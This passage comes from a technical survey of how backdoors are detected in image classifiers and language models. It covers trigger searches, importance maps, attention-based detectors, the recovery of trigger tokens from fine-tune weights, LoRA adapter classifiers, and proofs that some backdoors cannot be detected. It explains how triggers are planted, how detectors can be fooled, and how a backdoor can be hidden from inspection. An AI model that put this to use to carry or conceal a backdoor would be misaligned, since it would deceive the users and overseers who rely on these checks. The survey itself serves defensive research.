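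Such a search could miss a weak backdoor. In the noisy classifier at p = 20%, flipping the classification of the average input takes a change of 1.19 along the trigger but only 1.0 along the signal, so a search for the smallest change to a single coordinate would return the signal.

The other two networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular units. Their recovered patterns were 6 and 11 times smaller than the original triggers and in different places, although they activated the same units. A recovered pattern is therefore evidence of a shortcut to a class, but it may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

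Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, restricted the search further. They took the pattern's colours from an existing picture, which they called the canvas, and learned only the mask:

x′ = m·canvas + (1 − m)·x

minimise: −log(probability of the target class) + α·(average of m)

Here α is about 0.2. After the search, they kept only the pixels with the highest mask values, up to a chosen share of the picture, and cut them out of the canvas. They repeated this with several canvases and chose the most effective pattern.

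The fixed canvas was meant to stop the search from producing an adversarial pattern. When Zhao and colleagues let the search change the canvas as well, the patterns for ImageNet classes ended up mostly in the corners and showed nothing recognisable. The drawback of a fixed canvas is that the mask can't produce a colour the canvas lacks.

On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, patterns covering 1% of the picture, about ten pixels, revealed the trigger, and closely matched it when the training pictures had not been randomly shifted or flipped. Patterns of this size hardly worked on a clean network. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a pattern made the clean network assign other pictures to the target class, relative to its normal accuracy on that class. The average was 3% for patterns covering 1% of the picture, 59% at 5% and 88% at 10%. A working pattern is therefore good evidence of a backdoor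 only if it is tiny, because larger patterns also work on clean networks.

They also cut out the tenth of each ImageNet picture that Grad-CAM marked as most important and pasted it onto pictures of other classes. This seldom changed the predicted class, so a region can matter for the decision on one picture without being enough to force that decision on others.

Some later methods look for the trigger's effects inside the network instead of searching for its pixels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reconstructs the changes that a trigger makes to the network's internal features. Granziol and Flynn's eigenvectors still produce a picture of the trigger, but without a separate search for each class. The two older searches don't carry over directly to language models because they blend a pattern gradually into the input, and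 a word can't be partly present in a prompt.

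## How well importance maps reveal a trigger

An importance map of an ordinary photograph is hard to check, because nobody knows for certain which pixels made the network answer "horse". With a backdoored network, the experimenter chose the trigger, knows which pixels it covers, and can confirm that adding it changes the answer from "horse" to "dog". A good map of the triggered picture should therefore be bright on those pixels.

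Researchers can also replace the pixels a map marks brightest with those from the original image, which has no trigger. If the map marked the whole trigger, this removes it and leaves an ordinary photograph. Blanking out the pixels would instead give the network an unfamiliar kind of picture.

### Thirty-six backdoored networks

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, compared seven methods for making importance maps on 36 backdoored ImageNet networks, twelve each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half the networks had one target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The triggers were either in the bottom right corner or at random positions.

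Four of the methods use gradients: the plain input gradient; Grad-CAM; guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network; and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps. The other three alter the picture and measure how the output changes: occlusion; feature ablation, which changes fixed groups of pixels together; and LIME, which hides various combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results.

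Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the bright region of each map and calculated two scores:

overlap = area inside both the drawn rectangle and the trigger's / area inside either

recovery rate = share of pictures that return to their true class when the original pixels replace those in the drawn rectangle

Averaging their results over all 36 networks gives:

| Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
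|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |

No method had the best overlap on every type of network. LIME had the best recovery rate but the second-lowest overlap, probably because its rectangles were often too large. A rectangle around the whole picture would restore every answer, so a method can raise its recovery rate by marking too much. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME uncovers the entire trigger, but its low overlap means that it often marked many other pixels.

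On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM located small triggers less precisely because each cell of its grid is 32 pixels wide. With the trigger in the corner, its overlap was 0.16 for the 20-pixel square, 0.59 for the 40-pixel square and 0.74 for the 60-pixel square, while the recovery rate stayed between 92% and 100%. For the smallest trigger, the rectangle therefore covered about six times the trigger's area. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM instead marked only a small area inside the trigger, and its recovery rate for the 40-pixel square in the corner was just 13%.

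On VGG-16, the plain gradient marked only the edges of large triggers, and its recovery rate fell from 73% to 24% as the corner square grew from 20 to 60 pixels. Occlusion did worse when the trigger's position varied, because it moves its window in fixed steps. On ResNet-50, its overlap with the largest square fell from 0.54 in the corner to 0.11 at random positions.

The experimenter knows which pixels were added, but not how much each one matters to the network. A low overlap therefore doesn't always mean the map is wrong, because the network may need only part of the trigger. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle covered almost the entire trigger, yet the few trigger pixels left outside it still produced the target class.

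In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested nine methods on backdoored ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. Instead of using rectangles, they restored the original values of the image pixels that each map marked brightest and measured how often the attack still worked. They also calculated trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that were among the brightest. For visible triggers, methods that score each pixel separately generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method. Variants of the plain gradient did best on CIFAR-10, while integrated gradients and related methods did best on traffic signs and varied less between datasets.

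These rankings depend on the settings. Gradient maps located the trigger better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of each score, and Grad-CAM worked better when they used it to explain the target class's probability instead of its raw score.

They also found that neither a more visible trigger nor a higher poison fraction improved trigger recall much. They suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so the weights need little fine adjustment. Saturation may also contribute, since adding more poison changes little once the backdoor works on nearly every picture.

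### When the patch would be bright anyway

A square with sharp edges stands out in a photograph, so a method that only traced edges could score well in these tests. To rule this out, researchers need to make a map with the same method for a network that ignores the square.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class. The labels stayed correct, as with the source tag on the horse photographs. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to pictures it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and "normal" if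 it moved fewer than 10%.

They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a tagged picture marks only the tag. Averaged over the three tasks, the scores for the tag were:

| Method | Spurious network's map vs ideal map, tagged pictures | Normal network's map vs ideal map, tagged pictures | Spurious vs normal network's map, clean pictures |
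|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture.)

On tagged pictures, the importance maps of a network that ignored the tag matched the ideal map almost as well as those of a network that relied on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient even matched it better in normal networks (0.76) than in spurious ones (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network relies on the tag. The evidence is stronger if the tag is much fainter in a clean network's map, or if covering the tag changes the network's answer.

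Another check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. This removes everything the network learned, so if the map barely changes, it must come mostly from the picture. A similar check compares a normal network with one trained on random labels, and Lin and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which maps of the two looked alike. Yang and colleagues object that randomising the weights also changes the function that the map is supposed to explain. That is a good reason not to use the check to measure accuracy, but it still works as a minimum requirement, because a map that looks the same whatever the weights are can't show a rule stored in them. There is reason to worry about guided backpropagation in particular, because it matched the ideal map best in the table, but its maps also differed least between spurious and normal networks.

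The evidence from a medical study is weaker because it lacks such a comparison. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, after adding a trigger, a tiny black square, to 40% of the training images. They drew Grad-CAM maps for one X-ray after epochs 1, 4 and 12. The last convolutional layer's map was brightest around the centre of the lungs, but adding the trigger moved the bright area toward the breastbone, where the square was. This had already happened after the first epoch, which fits the finding that networks often learn a trigger early.

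A map from a middle layer located the square more precisely, especially after epochs 1 and 4. Both layers' grids had the same number of cells, so a finer grid can't be the reason. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that earlier layers are better at detecting simple features such as a small black square. But they show only one example and give no overlap score. They also didn't test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect to see disease, where the shift would be much harder to notice.

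### Patches that work only in combination

A map gives each pixel a score, but a trigger may depend on something else in the picture. Suppose u and v are 1 when two patches are present and 0 when they are absent, and compare two networks:

f(u, v) = u·v

f(u, v) = ½(u + v)

Two networks can respond differently to a trigger made of two patches and still have the same importance map. Suppose the first network responds only when both patches are present, while in the second each patch contributes half of the output. When both patches are present, integrated gradients assign ½ to each patch in both networks. Removing one patch distinguishes the networks, because the output falls to 0 in the first and to ½ in the second.

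Kumari and colleagues built both kinds of dependence into real networks to test Xplain, their modified version of integrated gradients. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures with a decoy patch, which left the label unchanged, and on pictures that also had a true trigger. In the version with small patches, the true trigger worked 98.35% of the time and the decoy 0.02%. The four existing methods they tested, all relatives of integrated gradients, made the decoy too bright. In another experiment, two small patches worked 98.94% of the time together but less than 4% of the time alone. They report that only Xplain did not assign too much importance to a patch that appeared alone, and that it detected the connection between the two.

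However, they were testing their own method and judged the maps of triggered pictures by eye. Xplain also came first in all twelve of their numerical comparisons, but these measured how well a map ranks a picture's pixels in general, not how well it locates a trigger.

### Vision transformers

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides a picture into square patches and uses attention to combine them. For each picture, several units called heads calculate in parallel how much information to take from each patch. Researchers can map these amounts to see where information comes from, but not how it changes the score for a class.

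Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found a large difference between the two families. Their poisoned pictures had correct labels and no visible trigger, and only at test time did a 30×30 square appear. For the transformers, they multiplied the attention by the gradient of the class score. For the convolutional networks, they used Grad-CAM and similar methods. They then placed a black square of the same size over the brightest point of each map:

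| Network | Family | Overlap with trigger | Attack success before covering | Attack success after covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% |

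Subramanya and colleagues tried three map methods on ResNet-18, and all of them failed. They attribute the failure to the architecture rather than the methods, but this conclusion is too strong because all three methods rely on coarse maps from inside the network. Lin and colleagues tested guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with triggers that were visible in the training data, and it reached an average overlap of 0.58.

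The training method may also have mattered. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer, so the hidden layers could not develop a trigger detector. The same was true of the transformers, whose existing features probably already responded strongly to an odd square.

More recent work looks at the pattern of attention itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, observed that different heads normally attend to different parts of a picture, but that a conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the same spot. They measure this by how similar the heads' attention is, averaged over all pairs of heads in a layer. Their method calculates the normal range from a small set of clean pictures, which can come from a different dataset, and flags any input that scores more than three standard deviations above the average. With 128 such pictures, it caught every triggered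 input in an attack on CLIP, a model that links images and text, and wrongly flagged only 0.17% of clean ones. (This figure also includes a second test, for triggers that cover the whole picture.)

All three patch attacks in the *DetectViT* experiments used triggers optimised by computer, and at least one trigger was designed to attract attention. A plain red square might stand out less. Unlike the overlap tests, *DetectViT* measures whether an input is suspicious, not which pixels are responsible.

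*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) also proposes using attention to locate triggers, in this case in language models that accept images. It argues that an older saliency method for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly to these models because their architecture is too different.

### Triggers spread over the whole picture

A faint pattern over the whole picture can't draw every head to one spot. Huang and colleagues found that with such a trigger, some heads spread their attention over nearly all patches while others concentrated on a few. They therefore added a second test, based on the entropy of each head's attention:

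entropy = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to patch i. The entropy is zero if a head attends to a single patch and highest if it attends to all patches equally. An unusually large variance between heads flags the input. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, also found that transformers process fixed patches and stealthy, spread-out triggers in different ways.

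A spread-out trigger is hard to see in an ordinary importance map because its effect is divided among many pixels, so each one is faint, as in the earlier digit example. Overlap with the trigger is also useless as a score when the trigger covers the whole image, because any bright region lies inside it. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, all four map methods did poorly at showing that a network relied on a blurred background, even on pictures that contained the blur.

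Yang and colleagues got better results with invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, replacing the pixels that the best maps marked stopped the attack effectively, and even Grad-CAM was competitive. But on larger pictures, these triggers were so fragile that replacing randomly chosen pixels also stopped the attack easily, so Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of this test. The same fragility may explain some of the success on the smaller pictures.

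### Finding a trigger nobody knows about

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers gave the method a picture that contained the trigger, so the tests measure how well a map can confirm a suspected trigger. The owner of a network usually has only clean pictures and doesn't know what to look for, which makes discovering a trigger much harder.

An importance map may not reveal a trigger if the input doesn't contain it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, and found that a small set of attention heads concentrated on the trigger words. This happened only when the trigger was present, so inspecting attention on clean sentences would have missed it.

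Adebayo and colleagues tested whether importance maps can reveal an unknown spurious signal by comparing maps of clean pictures from normal networks and from networks that had learned such a signal. If the maps look the same, people can't use them to discover the problem. They conclude that the methods don't reliably reveal an unknown signal, but their similarity scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For three of the four methods, the average score was between 0.36 and 0.38, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, the measure doesn't compare two normal networks trained separately, whose maps might differ just as much.

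Their study with 200 people is more direct evidence. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. Some participants knew about possible spurious signals and others didn't. The median ratings for the spurious network were:

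| Explanation | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on an idea that the user specifies, such as "text tag". They were the only explanation that led people to reject the spurious network, and only when people knew what to look for. The maps had some effect on uninformed participants, who gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a 3, the middle of the scale. A network rated 3 could still end up in use.

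Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They first criticised the similarity measure, which gave maps of pure noise a score of 0.965 out of a perfect 1 against the ideal map in a toy test with tagged pictures.

They then replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two groups using integrated-gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

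The hardest cases were clean pictures from classes unrelated to the signal. On a set of flat shapes, the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the signal. On a set of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person could have used to reach the same answers.

A shortcut can leave traces in maps of clean pictures. But the classifier needed many networks trained with the same signal to learn what those traces look like, and someone searching for an unknown trigger has no such networks. The traces may also be harder to find in maps of photographs than in maps of simple shapes. People can manipulate explanations, including these maps, so a normal-looking map doesn't prove that a network has no backdoor.

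## Finding the trigger in the weights of language models

Nobody can test every phrase that might be a language model's trigger, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some six billion billion four-token sequences. But a backdoored model has to detect its trigger somewhere between input and output, and the weights that do this are present whether or not the input contains the trigger. Researchers have therefore studied where the detection happens and whether they can recover the phrase from the weights alone.

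### Where the model processes the trigger

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French or German.

The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger that, like the real one, was three Latin words long and had the same number of tokens. They then replaced the output of one part of the network with its output from a run with the real trigger. If a French continuation became more likely, that part carried information about the trigger. They repeated this layer by layer and found that the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

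They also patched individual attention heads and listed the ten with the largest effect. They compared this list with the ten heads that mattered most when no trigger was present and the preceding text was in French or German. The lists shared between three and six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01.

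Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor reuses the model's existing language components rather than forming separate ones. The evidence for this is stronger at the backdoor's output end than in the part that recognises the trigger. A backdoor that switches languages must eventually affect whatever determines the output language. In the 8-billion-weight model, the three heads most clearly shared by the backdoor and ordinary French processing were in layers 27 and 30, long after the trigger's representation had formed. The early layers could still contain something specific to the trigger, like the trigger detectors in image classifiers.

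Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on how well the two larger models predicted French text. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

Late attention heads matter in older models too. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* compares 450 backdoored and 450 clean BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. In many heads, most tokens attend most strongly to the same token. Some of these heads focus on separators such as full stops. In 86% of the backdoored models and 1% of the clean ones, at least one such head switched its focus to the trigger when the trigger was present. For heads that focus on emotionally strong words,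 the figures were 79% and 10%.

Most of the switching heads were in the last three of BERT's twelve layers. Disabling all of them raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 31 percentage points. The attack had succeeded about 97% of the time, so roughly two thirds of triggered reviews would still get the wrong label. These heads therefore account for only part of the backdoor.

### Reading tokens from a weight difference

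If a model recognises its trigger in its early layers, those layers are a sensible place to look for the phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to do this without running the suspect model or knowing anything about the trigger. The method needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one as a reference and five to show what is normal.

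It begins by subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect model's. The two-weight classifier shows why this helps. With p = 0.05 and a = 2, poisoning moved the signal weight from 0.5 to 0.456 and the trigger weight from 0 to 0.121. The trigger weight is still the smaller of the two, but it changed more, by 0.121 compared with −0.044 for the signal weight.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and every layer transforms that list further, so no single weight corresponds to a token. Khilar estimates a token's typical list as it reaches a given layer by running the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", each followed by the token, and averaging the resulting lists. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the owner can reuse the averages for every suspect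 model.

Next, the method multiplies this typical representation, x(k) for token k, by the weight difference ΔW and measures the size of the result:

raw score(k) = average over the matrices of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

The score is large if fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. Khilar uses only the matrices that take in a token's representation: the query, key and value matrices of the attention block and the input matrices of the feed-forward block. The scan covers layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and scores the two kinds of block separately, so each token gets ten scores.

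This approach found the trigger word in all twelve backdoored models tested, counting variants in capitalisation as matches. Using the plain embedding at every layer found it in only eight, because a token's representation becomes less like its embedding as it passes through the network.

### Why the scores need standardising

Raw token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model have a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same directions, so tokens that lie along those directions score highly regardless of what the model was fine-tuned on. A high raw score may therefore reflect the base model more than a backdoor.

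Khilar corrects for this by comparing each token with its own normal range. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair yields a weight difference that contains no backdoor. If μ(k) is the token's average raw score over these pairs and s(k) is its standard deviation, then

standardised score(k) = (raw score(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose a common word has a raw score of 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. A rarer word with a raw score of 2.0, a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a standardised score of 10. The rarer word has changed far more than usual, even though its raw score is lower.

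Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without standardising the score. In one comparison, the standardised score ranked a trigger token first in all three models, and the raw score did so in none. In an earlier series of tests, however, the raw score found a trigger token in 11 of 12 backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. It found none in three versions of GPT-2-medium, while the standardised score found one in all three. Standardising is therefore essential for a method that has to work on more than one base model, even if the raw score is sometimes enough.

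In the last step, the method assigns each token the highest of its ten standardised scores, discards punctuation and tokens shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token left.

### "Quartz ledger"

In one of the test models, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". Khilar had fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question.

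The model splits the phrase into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method computes a standardised score for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The filter removes "Qu" and the colon, so only "artz" and "ledger" would count as correct, and the method returns "ledger".

The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which were similar to the trigger but appeared with correct answers. They were meant to keep the method from succeeding just by detecting that some opening phrase was special. However, "ledger" occurs in both the trigger and two of the decoys. The result greatly narrows the search, but the owner still has to run the model on complete phrases to find which one activates the backdoor.

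The score may also partly reflect how often a word appeared in the fine-tuning data. In a test on six earlier triggers, the method was right all six times when the comparison models were ordinary clean fine-tunes. With what Khilar calls a prefix-aware reference, it was right four times. The other two times it returned a word from a decoy, giving "record" when the trigger was "Violet ledger:" and "signal" when it was "Tundra beacon:".

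### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These models store weights and normalise their internal values differently, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture. However, the 14 backdoors used only six trigger phrases, each in two or three models. The method also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which aren't included in the 14 because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

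For comparison, Khilar cites a method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms, by running each suspect model. The two methods have not been tested on the same models, so the figures don't show which is better.

The owner can also use these scores for the easier task of checking whether a model has any backdoor, flagging it if its highest score exceeds every score seen in clean models. At first this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled each weight difference to a normal size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

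All the backdoors made the model repeat a wrong suggestion about a capital city, an artificial task with a single kind of misbehaviour. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a much larger share than the few hundred documents that can plant a backdoor during pretraining. The models in the main tests had at most about half a billion weights. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th.

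Khilar also kept the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. This made the test harder in one way, because an older method finds trigger words by how far their embeddings have moved, and here they hadn't moved. But Khilar did not test what happens when fine-tuning changes the embeddings too. An attacker who knows how the test works can also defeat it.

### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

Restoring the weights in which the method finds the trigger does not remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. The backdoor can therefore work without the weight changes that reveal the trigger.

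Further resets suggested that the behaviour depends on roughly the first eight layers, with a lot of redundancy, since no block of four layers was necessary. To disable the backdoor in three models, Khilar had to reset 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. The scan covers only every other layer and some matrices in each, so the remaining changes may be enough to recognise the trigger. The location roughly agrees with the result of Lasnier and colleagues, since 7.5% to 25% of a 32-layer network is about layers 2 to 8.

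The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, further training on clean data had completely destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. A positive result is therefore evidence that the model once learned something special about a word, but checking whether the backdoor still works requires testing the model with that word.

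A token that only correlates with the trigger is still useful for blocking the attack. On six models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced attack success from 100% to 5% on average, with no loss of clean accuracy. Khilar also edited the weights so that the early layers could no longer respond to the token, which reduced attack success to 10%. This edit removes more than restoring the old weights would, because the base model could also process the token. By contrast, one more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 99% in a group of 17 models.

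### Detectors that only give a label

Earlier weight-based detectors detect whether a network has a backdoor but don't identify the trigger. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022), Hossain and Oates compressed the weights of many image networks to a common size. They then applied independent vector analysis, a form of matrix factorisation that splits several datasets into statistically independent components while accounting for what the datasets share. They trained an ordinary classifier on these components to tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

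They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 for networks that classify digits and 0.89 for networks that locate objects in photographs. For digits, classifying a network took about a ninth of the time Neural Cleanse needed to search for a trigger. But all the backdoored digit networks had the same trigger, a white patch that made them classify 0s as 9s, so the classifier may have learned to recognize only that backdoor.

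Newer detectors examine LoRA adapters. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves memory and compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, the adapter. The adapter already contains the weight difference, as the product of two thin matrices, so the owner doesn't have to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. People share adapters on public sites, and nobody can test each one on every possible phrase.

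Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices. Three of the five are the largest singular value, its share of the total and how evenly the rest is spread. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along each of its main directions, and a backdoor that always gives the same response to the same trigger should concentrate the adapter's change to the weights in one direction. The other two numbers measure the overall size of the change and whether a few entries are unusually large.

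For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, a simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters it had not seen. But the poisoned adapters used the same two triggers in training and testing, "cf" and "Important update:". To use this method in practice, an owner would need a large collection of poisoned adapters that resemble the unknown attack.

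The weights in this experiment did contain some information about the attacker's chosen output, the word "HACKED". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of change in one matrix of the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACKED", or 21 if there was none. The average was 21 for clean adapters, 20.4 at a poison fraction of 1%, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. The word became easier to find as the shortcut grew, but at 1% the list usually contained no related token, even though the classifier made no mistakes at any of these fractions.

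Different measurements seem to work in different experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the change separate clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in a model with 1.5 billion weights. In the three families that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested, overall size was the weakest of the five measures, with an average AUC of about 0.6 when used alone. Size also worked less well in a larger model. According to Khilar, the AUC in the first study fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, and the thresholds did not carry over.

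### Reading the effect instead of the trigger

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) learns more about a model than whether it is backdoored, without using a collection of poisoned models. The backdoored models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code. When the prompt contained a project name such as "the Beech trial", the code sent its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

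Khilar looks for the tokens a changed layer responds to, whereas Bulut looks for the tokens the change makes the model more likely to write. Bulut's script checks which output tokens the main directions of the weight difference point toward. It also feeds single tokens from ordinary answers into the last feed-forward block, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. In a backdoored model, the score for "invalid" rises where the model is about to write "test", which didn't happen in any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

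A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read this page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the altered address correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. When the description allowed the new address, it flagged only one.

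The page can't show the trigger, because it is calculated from single tokens and contains no information about when the change takes effect. It therefore complements Khilar's method, which finds part of the trigger but not what the trigger does. Nobody has yet combined the two on the same models.

Bulut also tested whether the page simply lists words from the fine-tuning data, a possible weakness of Khilar's score. Some clean models trained on as many ".invalid" addresses, but only for tasks that asked for them. The word appeared on 2 of the 736 pages for these models, so in this case the page mostly reflected the hidden rule.

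The method was much less reliable for other backdoors. Detection ranged from 14 of 16 models to none of 12, depending on what the backdoor did to the code. The method also detected none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only the attention blocks, so the part of the page that relies on the last feed-forward block was empty. Even for fully fine-tuned models, Bulut couldn't show that the language model did better than a short script applying fixed rules to the same page.

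A test that runs the model did at least as well and took little compute. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, none containing the trigger, and listed the tokens that the suspect model made at least twice as likely as the base model did. Given this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. These backdoors therefore slightly changed the models' probabilities even on clean inputs, although the models almost always still wrote the correct address.

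### What the undetectability proofs assume

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect. This is compatible with the results above because the proofs assume a stronger attacker, a company that trains a model for a client and can tamper with the training itself.

The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a hidden mechanism to an existing model. The mechanism checks the input for a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes the check. A client who can only query the model can't find any input on which it differs from the original without breaking the signature scheme.

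The second construction, for networks with frozen random features, hides the backdoor even from a client who can read every weight and all the training data. The company trains the network normally on clean data but puts a secret pattern in the numbers that are supposed to be random. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient program can tell these numbers from truly random ones.

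Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct backdoors for a large class of deep networks that a client can't reliably detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. This is because the backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution over weights. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs.

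In all of these constructions, the attacker sets some of the weights, either directly or through the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who only poisons data leaves the weights to gradient descent, which isn't designed to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier work had found statistical traces left by poisoned examples.

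### Rules that poisoning can and cannot plant

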